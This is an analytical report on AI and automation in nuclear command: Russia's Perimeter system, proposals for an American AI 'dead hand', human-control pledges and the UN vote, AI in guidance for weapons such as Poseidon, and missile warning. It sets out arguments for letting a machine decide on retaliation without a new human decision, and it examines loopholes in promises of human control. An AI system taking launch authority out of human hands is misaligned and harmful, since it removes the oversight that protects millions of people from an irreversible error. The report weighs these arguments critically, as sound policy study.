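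Russian engineers call a system "automated" if it consists of staff and the equipment that helps them, and "automatic" if it runs without staff. The Perimeter that Thompson describes is automated, and the version that the planners rejected was automatic. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, and that in a retaliatory strike it could carry the order to launchers that no other signal could reach. His account makes it sound more like a backup radio than a doomsday machine, though he had no obvious reason to give a full description.

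Requiring several conditions at once protects less against error when a single event can meet more than one of them. Suppose the explosion sensors and the communication links each gave a false reading in one crisis out of a thousand. If they failed independently, both would be wrong in about one crisis out of a million. But one nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, would both set off the sensors and cut off the General Staff. The General Staff would be most likely to have switched the system on during a crisis, when such an explosion would look most like an attack. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rises in a crisis. RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war involving Russia.

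### The case for automatic retaliation

Perimeter's defenders argue that it slows leaders down, because a leader who believes that retaliation will follow even after their own death has less reason to fire at the first report of incoming missiles. The leader can wait to find out whether the report is a false alarm, such as radar picking up a flock of geese (the example in the ABC News article). On this view, automatic retaliation is a safer substitute for launch on warning. The system's secrecy fits this explanation, because Perimeter could not have deterred an American attack if the United States didn't know about it, but it could still have reassured Soviet leaders.

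Another argument is that giving a machine the decision could deter a strike on the leadership. Very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons, so an attacker might hope to kill them all in the first few minutes, or that any survivors would see no point in killing millions of people when their own country was already destroyed. A machine would retaliate in either case. An attacker who knew this could not hope to escape retaliation and would have much less reason to attack. In theory, a country could therefore be safer if its leaders could not decide against retaliating.

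Time pressure is the argument that has drawn the most attention in the United States. In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave an American President with less warning, while detecting an attack, consulting, deciding and sending orders would still take time. They called this problem "attack-time compression". They considered other remedies, including a stronger ability to absorb an attack and respond later, and concluded that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using decisions made in advance.

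Despite its borrowed name, this proposal differs from Perimeter in timing. Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions, whereas a system meant to solve the problem of short warning would have to act within the warning time, and therefore probably before anything had exploded. It would amount to launch on warning without the President. The argument that a dead hand gives leaders time to think supports the Soviet design but not the American one.

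### The objections

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He said that nobody in the department was a stronger advocate of military AI, but that nuclear command and control was the one area that gave him pause.

The most basic objection is that nobody can undo a mistaken launch. An ordinary automated system can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because people notice and correct its errors. A ballistic missile can't be called back, and the other side would retaliate even if the launch was a mistake. Past false alarms ended harmlessly partly because people had doubts that no designer had written into the system.

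Before a machine could be given the decision to launch, someone would have to show that it was reliable enough. This holds even if AI, which has become far more capable since 2019, could soon judge an attack better than a tired officer. Suppose that a system evaluates 1,000 suspicious events a year and that a government will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false launch each year. (This is generous, since it adds up to about a 5% chance over fifty years.) The system may then be wrong about no more than one event in a million. By a standard statistical rule, *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so the engineers would need about three million realistic tests without an error. They could run that many in simulation, but simulations contain only the situations that someone thought of, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack on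 a nuclear-armed state to check them against.

An enemy, or a third party that wanted two other countries to destroy each other, could also try to deceive the machine. People can be deceived too, but they can telephone someone, or ask why an adversary would attack with only five missiles when there is no crisis. A system built for speed has fewer chances to make such checks. Its operators would also have to keep its exact conditions for launching secret, since anyone who knew them would know what to imitate. That secrecy conflicts with the deterrence argument, which depends on the enemy knowing how the system will respond.

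Submarines offer a way around the time problem. The United States, Britain and France keep ballistic missile submarines at sea, where an enemy can't easily find them. Those submarines could retaliate hours or days after a first strike that destroyed every silo and bomber base, so neither the President nor a machine would need to decide in ten minutes. This is the strongest reply to Lowther and McGiffin, at least for countries with enough submarines. That reply would weaken if AI and better sensors made submarines easy to find.

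Surviving weapons still need an order, and governments have found ways to give one without a machine. Each British Prime Minister writes letters of last resort, which stay in a safe aboard each missile submarine and tell the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Blair wrote that the United States instead delegated the decision. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, he wrote, senior American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checks nearly the same conditions, but under delegation an officer judges whether they have been met. Delegation has its own dangers, since it increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. But because it allows retaliation after national leaders are lost, the risk of a strike on the leadership is a weaker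 argument for automation than it first appears.

Leaders also have a selfish reason to refuse. Control over nuclear weapons is one of the greatest powers they have, and few would want to give it to a program written by subordinates or contractors. The Soviet rejection of the fully automatic version is consistent with this. But a dictator who fears that generals might disobey, or use delegated authority in a coup, may trust a machine more than an officer.

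North Korea may be willing to give a machine the decision to launch. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law doesn't mention AI or any machine, and officers with standing orders might carry out the strike. Still, no other government has said as clearly in public that it wants to retaliate without a new decision by its leadership. North Korea also has a small arsenal and good reason to fear a strike on its leader.

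### What governments have promised

Several states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises sound alike, but they cover different things.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Policy of one administration |
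| Joint statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022, repeated in 2025 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
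| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Safeguards that AI should not compromise, including human action in carrying out a President's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Human control of "relevant weapons systems" | National policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation |

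The joint Western statement is among the broadest, because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. It is also more current than the 2022 posture review. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on 31 October on behalf of all three countries, repeats the commitment, so the Trump administration has endorsed human control in an international forum.

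Section 1638 puts the American position into law in a limited way. It makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision. The first two go beyond the launch decision and could affect arming systems as well. However, "should not" is weak wording for a statute. Lawmakers from both parties introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have banned federal spending on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

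In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it. It doesn't cover warning, intelligence or advice. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement a valuable first step. China's white paper, a year after the promise, returned to broader wording. China hasn't withdrawn the promise, but it passed up an easy opportunity to repeat it.

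None of these promises specifies when the human decision has to happen, which may be their largest gap. A general switches Perimeter on with a message that contains part of the unlock codes. If sending that message counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons, then even a version of Perimeter with no one in the bunker would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, because a person would have made a conditional decision some hours earlier. Most people would find this reading absurd, but a government under pressure might not. A promise that a person must approve the launch after the attack, knowing the circumstances, would rule it out. Of the existing wordings, "in the loop" comes closest to this, but a lawyer could argue about which human step is enough.

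### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out any system that would start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. It also put the subject on the agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026.

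The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations press service. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it.

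The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the same statement they repeated their commitment to human control, so they were not voting against the principle. Japan abstained because it too wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Australia made the same criticism but voted in favour. The text is slightly more balanced than these criticisms suggest, because one paragraph encourages the use of AI to verify disarmament, but it offers much less to a state that hopes to use AI in warning or planning.

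Russia gave different reasons, which appear in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion of it. The delegate also called the initiative premature because states have not agreed on definitions of AI or human control. This last point suits a government that would rather promise nothing, but it is also correct, as Perimeter shows. Unlike the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia has made no pledge of its own that the resolution could quote.

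Some supporters had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate complained that the text did not address what human control specifically means for nuclear weapons. Switzerland also thought that one paragraph mixed general computer risks, such as intrusion, with risks particular to AI, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The Egyptian delegate, by contrast, said that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had withheld their support anyway.

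The Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed. The American warning about "a global governance regime", which Klare quotes, concerned this general resolution, not the nuclear one. The general resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

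### Whether the promises bind anyone

Almost none of these measures is legally binding between states. The General Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, even when worded as demands. The 2024 understanding is a political statement by two leaders, one of whom has left office. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but it does not cover how a nuclear-armed state makes its launch decisions. Section 1638 is American law, but Congress attached no penalty to it and could repeal it. A court also seems unlikely to enforce it during a nuclear crisis.

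A binding treaty also looks unlikely soon. Talks on autonomous weapons in conventional forces have gone on for much longer, and they ended in November 2026 with a diluted agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the agreement was diluted because large arms producers such as the United States and Russia opposed stronger terms, and that it left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, concludes that rivalry and uneven commitments also limit what the nuclear resolution can achieve.

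Verification would be harder still. A satellite can count missile silos, and under past treaties inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but neither method can show whether a program is allowed to send a launch order. An inspector would need access to a state's most secret networks, and the host would reasonably fear that the inspector was looking for ways to disable them. Even a complete inspection could soon be out of date, because engineers could install different software the next day. Because Perimeter is off in peacetime, an inspector could visit an ordinary, staffed command post and have no way of knowing what a switch would do in wartime.

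Physical parts are somewhat easier to check than software. A state could show that launching a missile requires two people in a particular room to turn keys, or that a lock accepts its code only from a keypad and not from a network. Inspectors might confirm this without examining any software. The state could still build a bypass, but it would have to do so at many launch sites, which would involve more people and a greater risk of discovery than changing a program. No nuclear-armed state has offered such inspections.

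States can also review their own nuclear systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is not enough to ask whether humans are in control, because AI may shape a leader's information or shorten the time for a decision without making the decision itself. It recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems for ways they could be used by accident or without authorisation. These reviews could cover secret software that a foreign inspector could not examine, but other countries would have to take the results on trust. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such agreements would go further than national reviews if governments could agree on what to show each other.

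A promise that cannot be verified is still useful. An officer or engineer who receives an improper request can cite it, and legislators can ask why a programme seems to break it. These effects are mostly domestic, so they are probably stronger in the United States, Britain and France than in Russia, China or North Korea. The promise should reassure a rival's military planners much less, because they have to consider what the country that made it would do in the worst week of a war.

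### What could change a government's mind

The United States seems unlikely to automate the launch decision. Its submarines, a public commitment and a law all give it reasons not to, and its officials have shown little interest. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continued, for example on protecting nuclear networks from cyberattack. Britain and France have similar reasons not to automate the decision.

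A state is more likely to be tempted to automate retaliation if it doubts that its weapons or leaders would survive a first strike. This applies most to North Korea, and to some extent to Pakistan. Russia has many more weapons, but it already has Perimeter, and the poor condition of its early-warning satellites could make a system that waits for actual explosions more attractive. An unexpected advance in finding submarines or mobile launchers would tempt more states to automate retaliation. So would convincing evidence that a rival had done so, although copying the rival would do little to help either side's weapons survive.

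If a state does give a machine the decision to launch, it will probably do so in stages. It might first give commanders authority to retaliate under certain conditions, then use sensors to determine whether those conditions hold, and then remove the last officer because communications are unreliable or the officer might refuse. None of these changes requires AI. A state would most likely introduce a trained model at the second stage, where software has to distinguish an attack from an accident, an earthquake or a failed radio link. The model's makers could truthfully describe it as an improvement to the sensors.

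## AI inside missiles, bombers and underwater drones

Nobody steers a ballistic missile after it leaves its silo, so promises about the launch decision don't cover its guidance software. Saalman reports a similar concern from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the American directive on autonomous weapons. He dislikes talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop because he thinks it wrongly implies that a person supervises a weapon all the way to impact, which is nearly impossible.

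Steering by a model fitted to data would be new. Its usefulness would depend mostly on how long the weapon travels and how much can change on the way.

### How the weapons find their targets

A ballistic missile does almost all its navigating in the first few minutes. Accelerometers measure every push on the missile, and gyroscopes track which way it is pointing. A computer adds up the pushes to get the speed, and the speeds to get the position. This method, called inertial guidance, needs no outside signal. Once the missile's speed and direction will carry the warhead to the target, the computer cuts off the thrust, and the warhead coasts for perhaps 25 minutes. At intercontinental range, an error of one foot per second when the thrust ends moves the point of impact by about a mile.

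A trained model could add little to a ballistic missile's guidance. The target is a fixed set of coordinates, the physics is well understood, and most warheads can't change course while they coast. The Trident missile's star sighting also needs only geometry, since the computer compares a star's measured position with the expected one and corrects the inertial system. Even a warhead that steers itself at the end of its flight doesn't need machine learning. In the 1980s the American Pershing II missile took radar images of the ground as its warhead fell, compared them with a stored map and moved its fins to correct its course. There is a better argument for using AI on a ballistic missile to get past missile defences. Saalman suggests that it could help to choose the best course of action against them, which might mean deciding when to turn or release decoys.

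A cruise missile may fly for several hours, and a typical aircraft inertial unit drifts by about a nautical mile per hour. American designers solved this problem during the Cold War with terrain matching. A radar altimeter measures the height of the ground below, and a computer matches the pattern of heights to a stored map. Some missiles also compare camera pictures with stored ones. Snow, new buildings or very flat ground can defeat these methods, and a neural network trained on many views of the same landscape could probably cope better. It could also help the missile avoid a radar that the planners didn't know about. But a nuclear warhead can be aimed less precisely than a conventional one, so the older methods may be good enough.

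A hypersonic glide vehicle falls somewhere between the two. A rocket lifts it, then it glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning as it goes. Each turn slows it and shortens its range, and its skin must not overheat. Engineers can write equations for this, but air at such speeds is hard to model, so corrections learned from flight data could be useful. Ordinary software is evidently enough, though, since the United States flew manoeuvring re-entry vehicles around 1980.

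Underwater vehicles have the hardest journey because they are slow, satellite navigation signals don't reach them at depth, and radio signals hardly do. If AI is suited to steering any nuclear weapon, it is probably one carried by an underwater vehicle.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, about 20 metres long, meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It seems to have become public in 2015, when Russian television filmed a briefing book at a meeting with Vladimir Putin. A chart in the book called it an "autonomous underwater vehicle", according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025).

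Underwater trials of Russia's Poseidon drone began in December 2018, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The crew of the submarine Belgorod apparently aborted a test in November 2022 and ejected a mock-up two months later. Newsday (2025) reported Putin's announcement that a Poseidon had run on nuclear power for the first time on 28 October 2025. TWZ found no independent verification, although six unidentified ships were off Novaya Zemlya, a Russian test area, that day. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe the weapon was operational as of March 2026. A second carrier submarine, the Khabarovsk, first went to sea on 17 August, according to Lrytas' *Rusija atlieka naujo povandeninio laivo, skirto leisti branduolinius dronus, bandymus* (2026). The Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported in October 2026 that trials were continuing and that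 experts expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

Analysts quoted by TWZ put the range at 6,200 miles, and *Izvestia* gives a top speed of 60 to 70 knots. A full-length trip would therefore take between three and four days, during which the vehicle would probably be out of contact. Its software would have to:

- keep track of its position, perhaps by comparing the depth of the seabed with a chart, much as a cruise missile compares hills;
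- keep it off the bottom and away from obstacles;
- run the reactor, and deal with a failed pump or sensor without help;
- decide what to do if something tries to intercept it.

Programmers could write rules for most of this. For example, the software can reduce power if the coolant gets too hot. Navigation could be fairly rough, because a mile of error would hardly matter if the target is a coastal city and the warhead has a yield of two megatons, as some arms control experts have suggested.

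How much AI Poseidon needs depends on whether its target moves, and Russian commentators have advertised it for use against both fixed and moving targets. Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, writes that it can attack anything from aircraft carrier groups to coastal fortifications, with conventional or nuclear warheads. A carrier at 30 knots can travel more than 700 nautical miles in a day. Unless somebody sent new coordinates, the torpedo would have to find the carrier by sound and tell it from a container ship, over the noise of its own high-speed travel. Trained models are good at this kind of recognition, unlike hand-written rules. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggested that states might see torpedoes that select targets or counter defences by themselves as a way to secure their ability to retaliate.

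They also disagree about how long it would be alone. Starchak points out that specialised submarines will carry the torpedoes, which makes them less autonomous. A crew would presumably keep custody of each one until launch. But the military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told *Izvestia* that a Poseidon could wait on duty in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. Such a weapon might sit unattended for months, and its receiver would have to accept every real order and reject every false one. Boltenkov is an outside commentator, so his account is weak evidence of what the Russian navy plans.

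None of these accounts describes machine learning on board. The Western analysts who credit Poseidon with AI could be right, but a vehicle can follow a programmed route on its own for days without AI. North Korea's state news agency said in March 2023 that the country's Haeil underwater drone had cruised for 59 hours on an oval and figure-eight course before its test warhead exploded. South Korean officials thought the North's claims were exaggerated, but even if they were accurate, the drone could have followed that course without machine learning.

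Civilian underwater vehicles give some idea of how much autonomy is normal. British researchers quoted by Marine Technology News found that underwater robots mostly perform "pre-defined missions with limited adaptability". The Swedish research vehicle Ran disappeared under Antarctic ice in January 2024, and its successor will have better software for emergencies. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, writes that the move from automation to real autonomy is at an early stage and will probably rely heavily on AI. Poseidon's designers started work years earlier, and Russia could well field it with conventional software and add trained models later. For now, the evidence for AI on Poseidon consists of claims by outside observers.

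### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which gives it a potentially unlimited range. C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that little was known about it and that many Western experts were sceptical. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests, which gave the experts reason for doubt. One missile sank, and the attempt to recover it killed five scientists and two soldiers. In October 2025 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours. Satellite pictures showed that by March 2026 builders had completed only four of nine suspected launcher garages at the likely base.

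After fifteen hours of flight with an ordinary inertial unit, Burevestnik would be about fifteen nautical miles off course. It would need corrections from satellites, stars or the ground, and an enemy could jam the satellite signals. Inertial drift is an old problem, but such a long flight makes it harder to solve. If planners fix the whole route in advance, Burevestnik differs from other cruise missiles mainly in its engine, and terrain matching near the target could be enough.

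AI would be much more valuable to Burevestnik if the missile had to find its own way around defences it met in flight, or circle for many hours and respond to new orders. Starchak mentions its flexible attack path, but that may only mean that planners have many routes to choose from, and no public evidence shows a trained model on board. Putin has said that Russia has yet to assign the missile to a class of weapon, so even its mission seems unsettled.

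### New American weapons

Sentinel is the easiest of the new American weapons to judge, because it is a ballistic missile. Its electronics will be decades newer than the Minuteman III's, and its makers may use AI to write or check the software, but a trained model would have as little to do in flight as it would on the older missile.

The Long-Range Standoff weapon (LRSO) is a stealthy nuclear cruise missile that bombers will release far from the target. It will replace a missile from the 1980s. Of the American nuclear weapons that fly to a target by themselves, LRSO is the most plausible place for a trained model, which could help it get past modern air defences by recognising radars and replanning its route. This is only a guess about what would be useful, because the Air Force has published almost nothing about LRSO's guidance.

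The B-21 is a carrier and will have a crew on board to fly it. AI could combine its sensor readings, warn of threats or suggest a new route. These are all supporting uses as long as the crew makes the decisions. There is slightly more evidence for AI on the old B-52. Saalman reports that the Air Force announced plans in 2023 to equip it with AgilePods, exchangeable containers that can hold AI-driven sensors. She reasons that the B-2 stealth bomber probably uses similar technology because it has similar needs, but the Air Force may well have met them in another way.

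### Chinese missiles credited with AI

China's DF-26 is a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Saalman credits it with AI in her summary, but in the body of the survey she writes only that AI pattern recognition "would" improve its ability to hit moving ships. The more cautious claim is more plausible. A ship can move several miles while the missile is in flight, so the warhead needs a sensor and some way to recognise the ship. China would most likely want this for a conventional attack. A DF-26 carrying a nuclear warhead to a fixed target could do so without the recognition software.

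Saalman thinks glide vehicles make AI for manoeuvring and avoiding interceptors much more likely, and calls the DF-27, which reportedly carries one, a prime candidate. But part of her evidence is the Air Force Early Warning Academy's AI for predicting a glider's course, which would help a defender rather than steer the glider.

Other Chinese research deals more directly with steering but still doesn't use machine learning in flight. Qiang and Duan, in a 2017 paper that Saalman cites, used "pigeon-inspired optimization" to estimate how air acts on a hypersonic vehicle. The method searches for the numbers that best fit the measurements in a way that imitates homing pigeons. Many people would call this AI, but engineers can run the search on the ground and put the resulting numbers into ordinary guidance equations, so the vehicle need not carry a neural network.

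The CJ-10, a subsonic cruise missile that may have a nuclear role, is a more plausible candidate for AI because of its long flight through air defences. Saalman writes that it "potentially" uses AI for manoeuvring, targeting and stealth. All of these claims about AI in Chinese weapons still come from outside observers.

### Carriers without crews

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that a state might want uncrewed aircraft and vessels to carry nuclear weapons, because they could strengthen its ability to retaliate. An uncrewed bomber could fly for longer than any pilot can stay awake, and might be cheap enough to disperse widely.

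An uncrewed bomber needs a rule for whether to continue or turn back if it loses radio contact on the way to its target. If it is programmed to continue, enemy jamming or a broken antenna could prevent a recall and turn a precautionary launch into a nuclear attack, so this rule sacrifices negative control. Programming it to turn back sacrifices positive control, because an enemy can then disarm the whole force by jamming the radio. A better AI pilot doesn't remove the choice, because the missing information is whether the President still wants the attack.

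Crewed bombers face the same choice, and the Air Force settled it during the Cold War by having crews turn back at a set point unless they received an order to go on. An uncrewed aircraft could follow that rule perfectly well. What it lacks is people who can notice that a message makes no sense, try another radio, or land somewhere safe and guard the weapon. (Crews are no guarantee either. In 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell.)

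Someone could also capture an uncrewed carrier. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, largely intact. Five years later Chinese sailors seized an American ocean research drone in the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and kept it for several days. If either drone had carried a nuclear weapon, its capture would have been a major crisis, even if the weapon's locks had held. A Poseidon waiting alone in the ocean would be at risk of capture the whole time.

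American officers have said that they want to keep crews. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he liked having a pilot in the loop, particularly for aircraft with a nuclear mission. But the Air Force has described the B-21 as designed to fly with or without a crew. Rand's remark is ten years old and not binding, so the Air Force could still decide to fly the aircraft without one. It would most naturally do so on conventional missions first.

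### Dual-capable drones and borrowed software

A dual-capable weapon or aircraft can carry either a nuclear or a conventional load. Saalman explains that American officials speak of "human control" for nuclear weapons but only of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional force. The standard for a dual-capable aircraft therefore changes when its ground crew changes the load, even though its software may stay the same.

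Trained models could reach nuclear delivery systems through AI that flies combat aircraft. The US Air Force already has AI that can fly fighters. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour and within 1,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot. AI has also flown the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental combat drone that has flown in formation with the nuclear-capable F-15E. Saalman suggests that such drones could support nuclear aircraft and might even get nuclear missions. The support role seems quite likely, but the only evidence for nuclear missions is that the technology would allow them.

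Russia's conventional and nuclear weapons overlap even more. According to Kristensen and colleagues, nearly every Russian delivery vehicle for shorter-range nuclear weapons is dual-capable. The conventional Kh-101 cruise missile, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, also has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. If Russian engineers added image recognition to the Kh-101 to get past jamming in Ukraine, keeping it out of the Kh-102 would take extra effort. Foreign analysts who found the new part in wreckage would then have good evidence of AI in the conventional missile and reason to suspect it in the nuclear version.

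### Locks and certification

Steering software can fail without causing a nuclear explosion, as long as the warhead stays safe. Arming therefore has much stricter standards and is the least likely place for a trained model. Trained models are best at making good guesses from unclear evidence, but an arming lock has to refuse every wrong code, and neither guessing nor speed helps it do that. Some permissive action links disable the weapon after several wrong codes, and a model that accepted a nearly correct code would weaken that protection.

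Engineers would struggle to prove by testing that AI was safe enough for the sensors that check for the right kind of flight, even though these seem a better place for it because they recognise patterns. Designers can't meet the one-in-a-billion limit on premature detonation by testing one complicated part, but they can combine simpler ones. If two safety switches fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so each needs a rate of only about one in 32,000. About 95,000 tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, which is feasible for a small mechanical switch. If one model that reads all the sensors replaced both switches, the engineers would need about three billion tests. They would also have to know that the tests covered every fire, crash and act of sabotage that could make the model fail.

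This problem may be harder for Poseidon. A ballistic missile's flight is easy to recognize from its violent acceleration, long coast and hot re-entry. But a torpedo on its way to attack a port moves much like one on a test run, so simple motion sensors would be poor at telling the two apart. The designers might instead rely on depth, elapsed time and a position calculated by software. Russia keeps its approach secret.

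Certification is a further barrier. Before an American aircraft may carry nuclear weapons, the Air Force has to certify that it works with them and keeps them safe. The F-35A fighter was certified in October 2023, after more than ten years of work. Engineers independent of the developers examine software that could affect a nuclear weapon's release or arming, looking for any way it could contribute to an accident or an unauthorised launch. They can trace hand-written code from input to output, but they can't do this with a trained model, and they would have to examine the model again each time it was retrained.

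Engineers can sometimes verify a neural network without reading its parameters like code. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved safety properties of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. To verify a model that arms a weapon, though, someone would first have to define a genuine delivery exactly, in terms of sensor readings. An engineer who could do that could usually build the definition into a simple switch and wouldn't need the model.

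## Detecting a missile attack

A missile warning system has to classify a hot spot over Siberia as a rocket, a forest fire or sunlight on a cloud. Trained models are much better suited to this task than to arming weapons. Warning is a supporting use of AI, but it could largely determine the President's decision.

### From launch to decision

Blair, the former missile officer who described Perimeter, set out minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian attack (*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, 2019). His timeline is for an attack with intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

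| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plumes and send the data to several command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
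| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 17–20 | The President chooses an option and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order, and the land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

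In Blair's timeline, the President has about seven minutes to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts it at two or three at best. Missiles from submarines near the coast would leave even less time, and Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles from such submarines to escape detection for their whole flight. Blair's timeline therefore describes the kind of attack the system detects best.

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, here infrared and radar, should confirm an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. The rising moon that set off the Thule radar in 1960 had no exhaust plume for an infrared sensor to detect, and a sunlit cloud that can trigger an infrared sensor doesn't return the radar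 echo of a missile.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. But in Blair's timeline the President's briefing begins before the radars have detected anything, and Hays suggests that detection by the main infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President. Perhaps the rule governs how confident commanders may be in a warning, but not when they call the President. Hays also notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves a gap in radar confirmation to the south.

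Officers assess the data in conference calls at three levels, according to Hart and Goldwater. In a missile display conference, duty officers decide whether a detection could be a threat. A threat assessment conference adds senior officers, who can start to protect the forces, for example by preparing command aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference adds the President. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 on possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

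No comparable current figures are public, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a Nautilus Institute study of a warning manual that Strategic Command issued in 2011. But Hayes cites an estimate that crews at the satellites' ground station in Colorado detect six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift. In recent wars, combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

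### Where a trained model could help

The 2011 manual divides warning into three jobs: detecting an event against background noise, judging whether it threatens anyone, and notifying the command centres. It also states that the rate of false reports can be adjusted but will never reach zero. A more sensitive detector picks up fainter missiles, but it also mistakes sunlight for missiles more often. A trained model might let the system detect the same share of missiles with fewer false reports, but it can't remove this trade-off.

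The clearest opportunity for AI is in the first minute of a missile's flight. The missile's plume changes in brightness as it climbs into thinner air and drops its stages. A neural network could use the whole sequence of images, not just the few features in a written rule. Warning crews were already comparing new plumes with recorded Soviet ones in 1980, so the United States must have a large library of examples by now.

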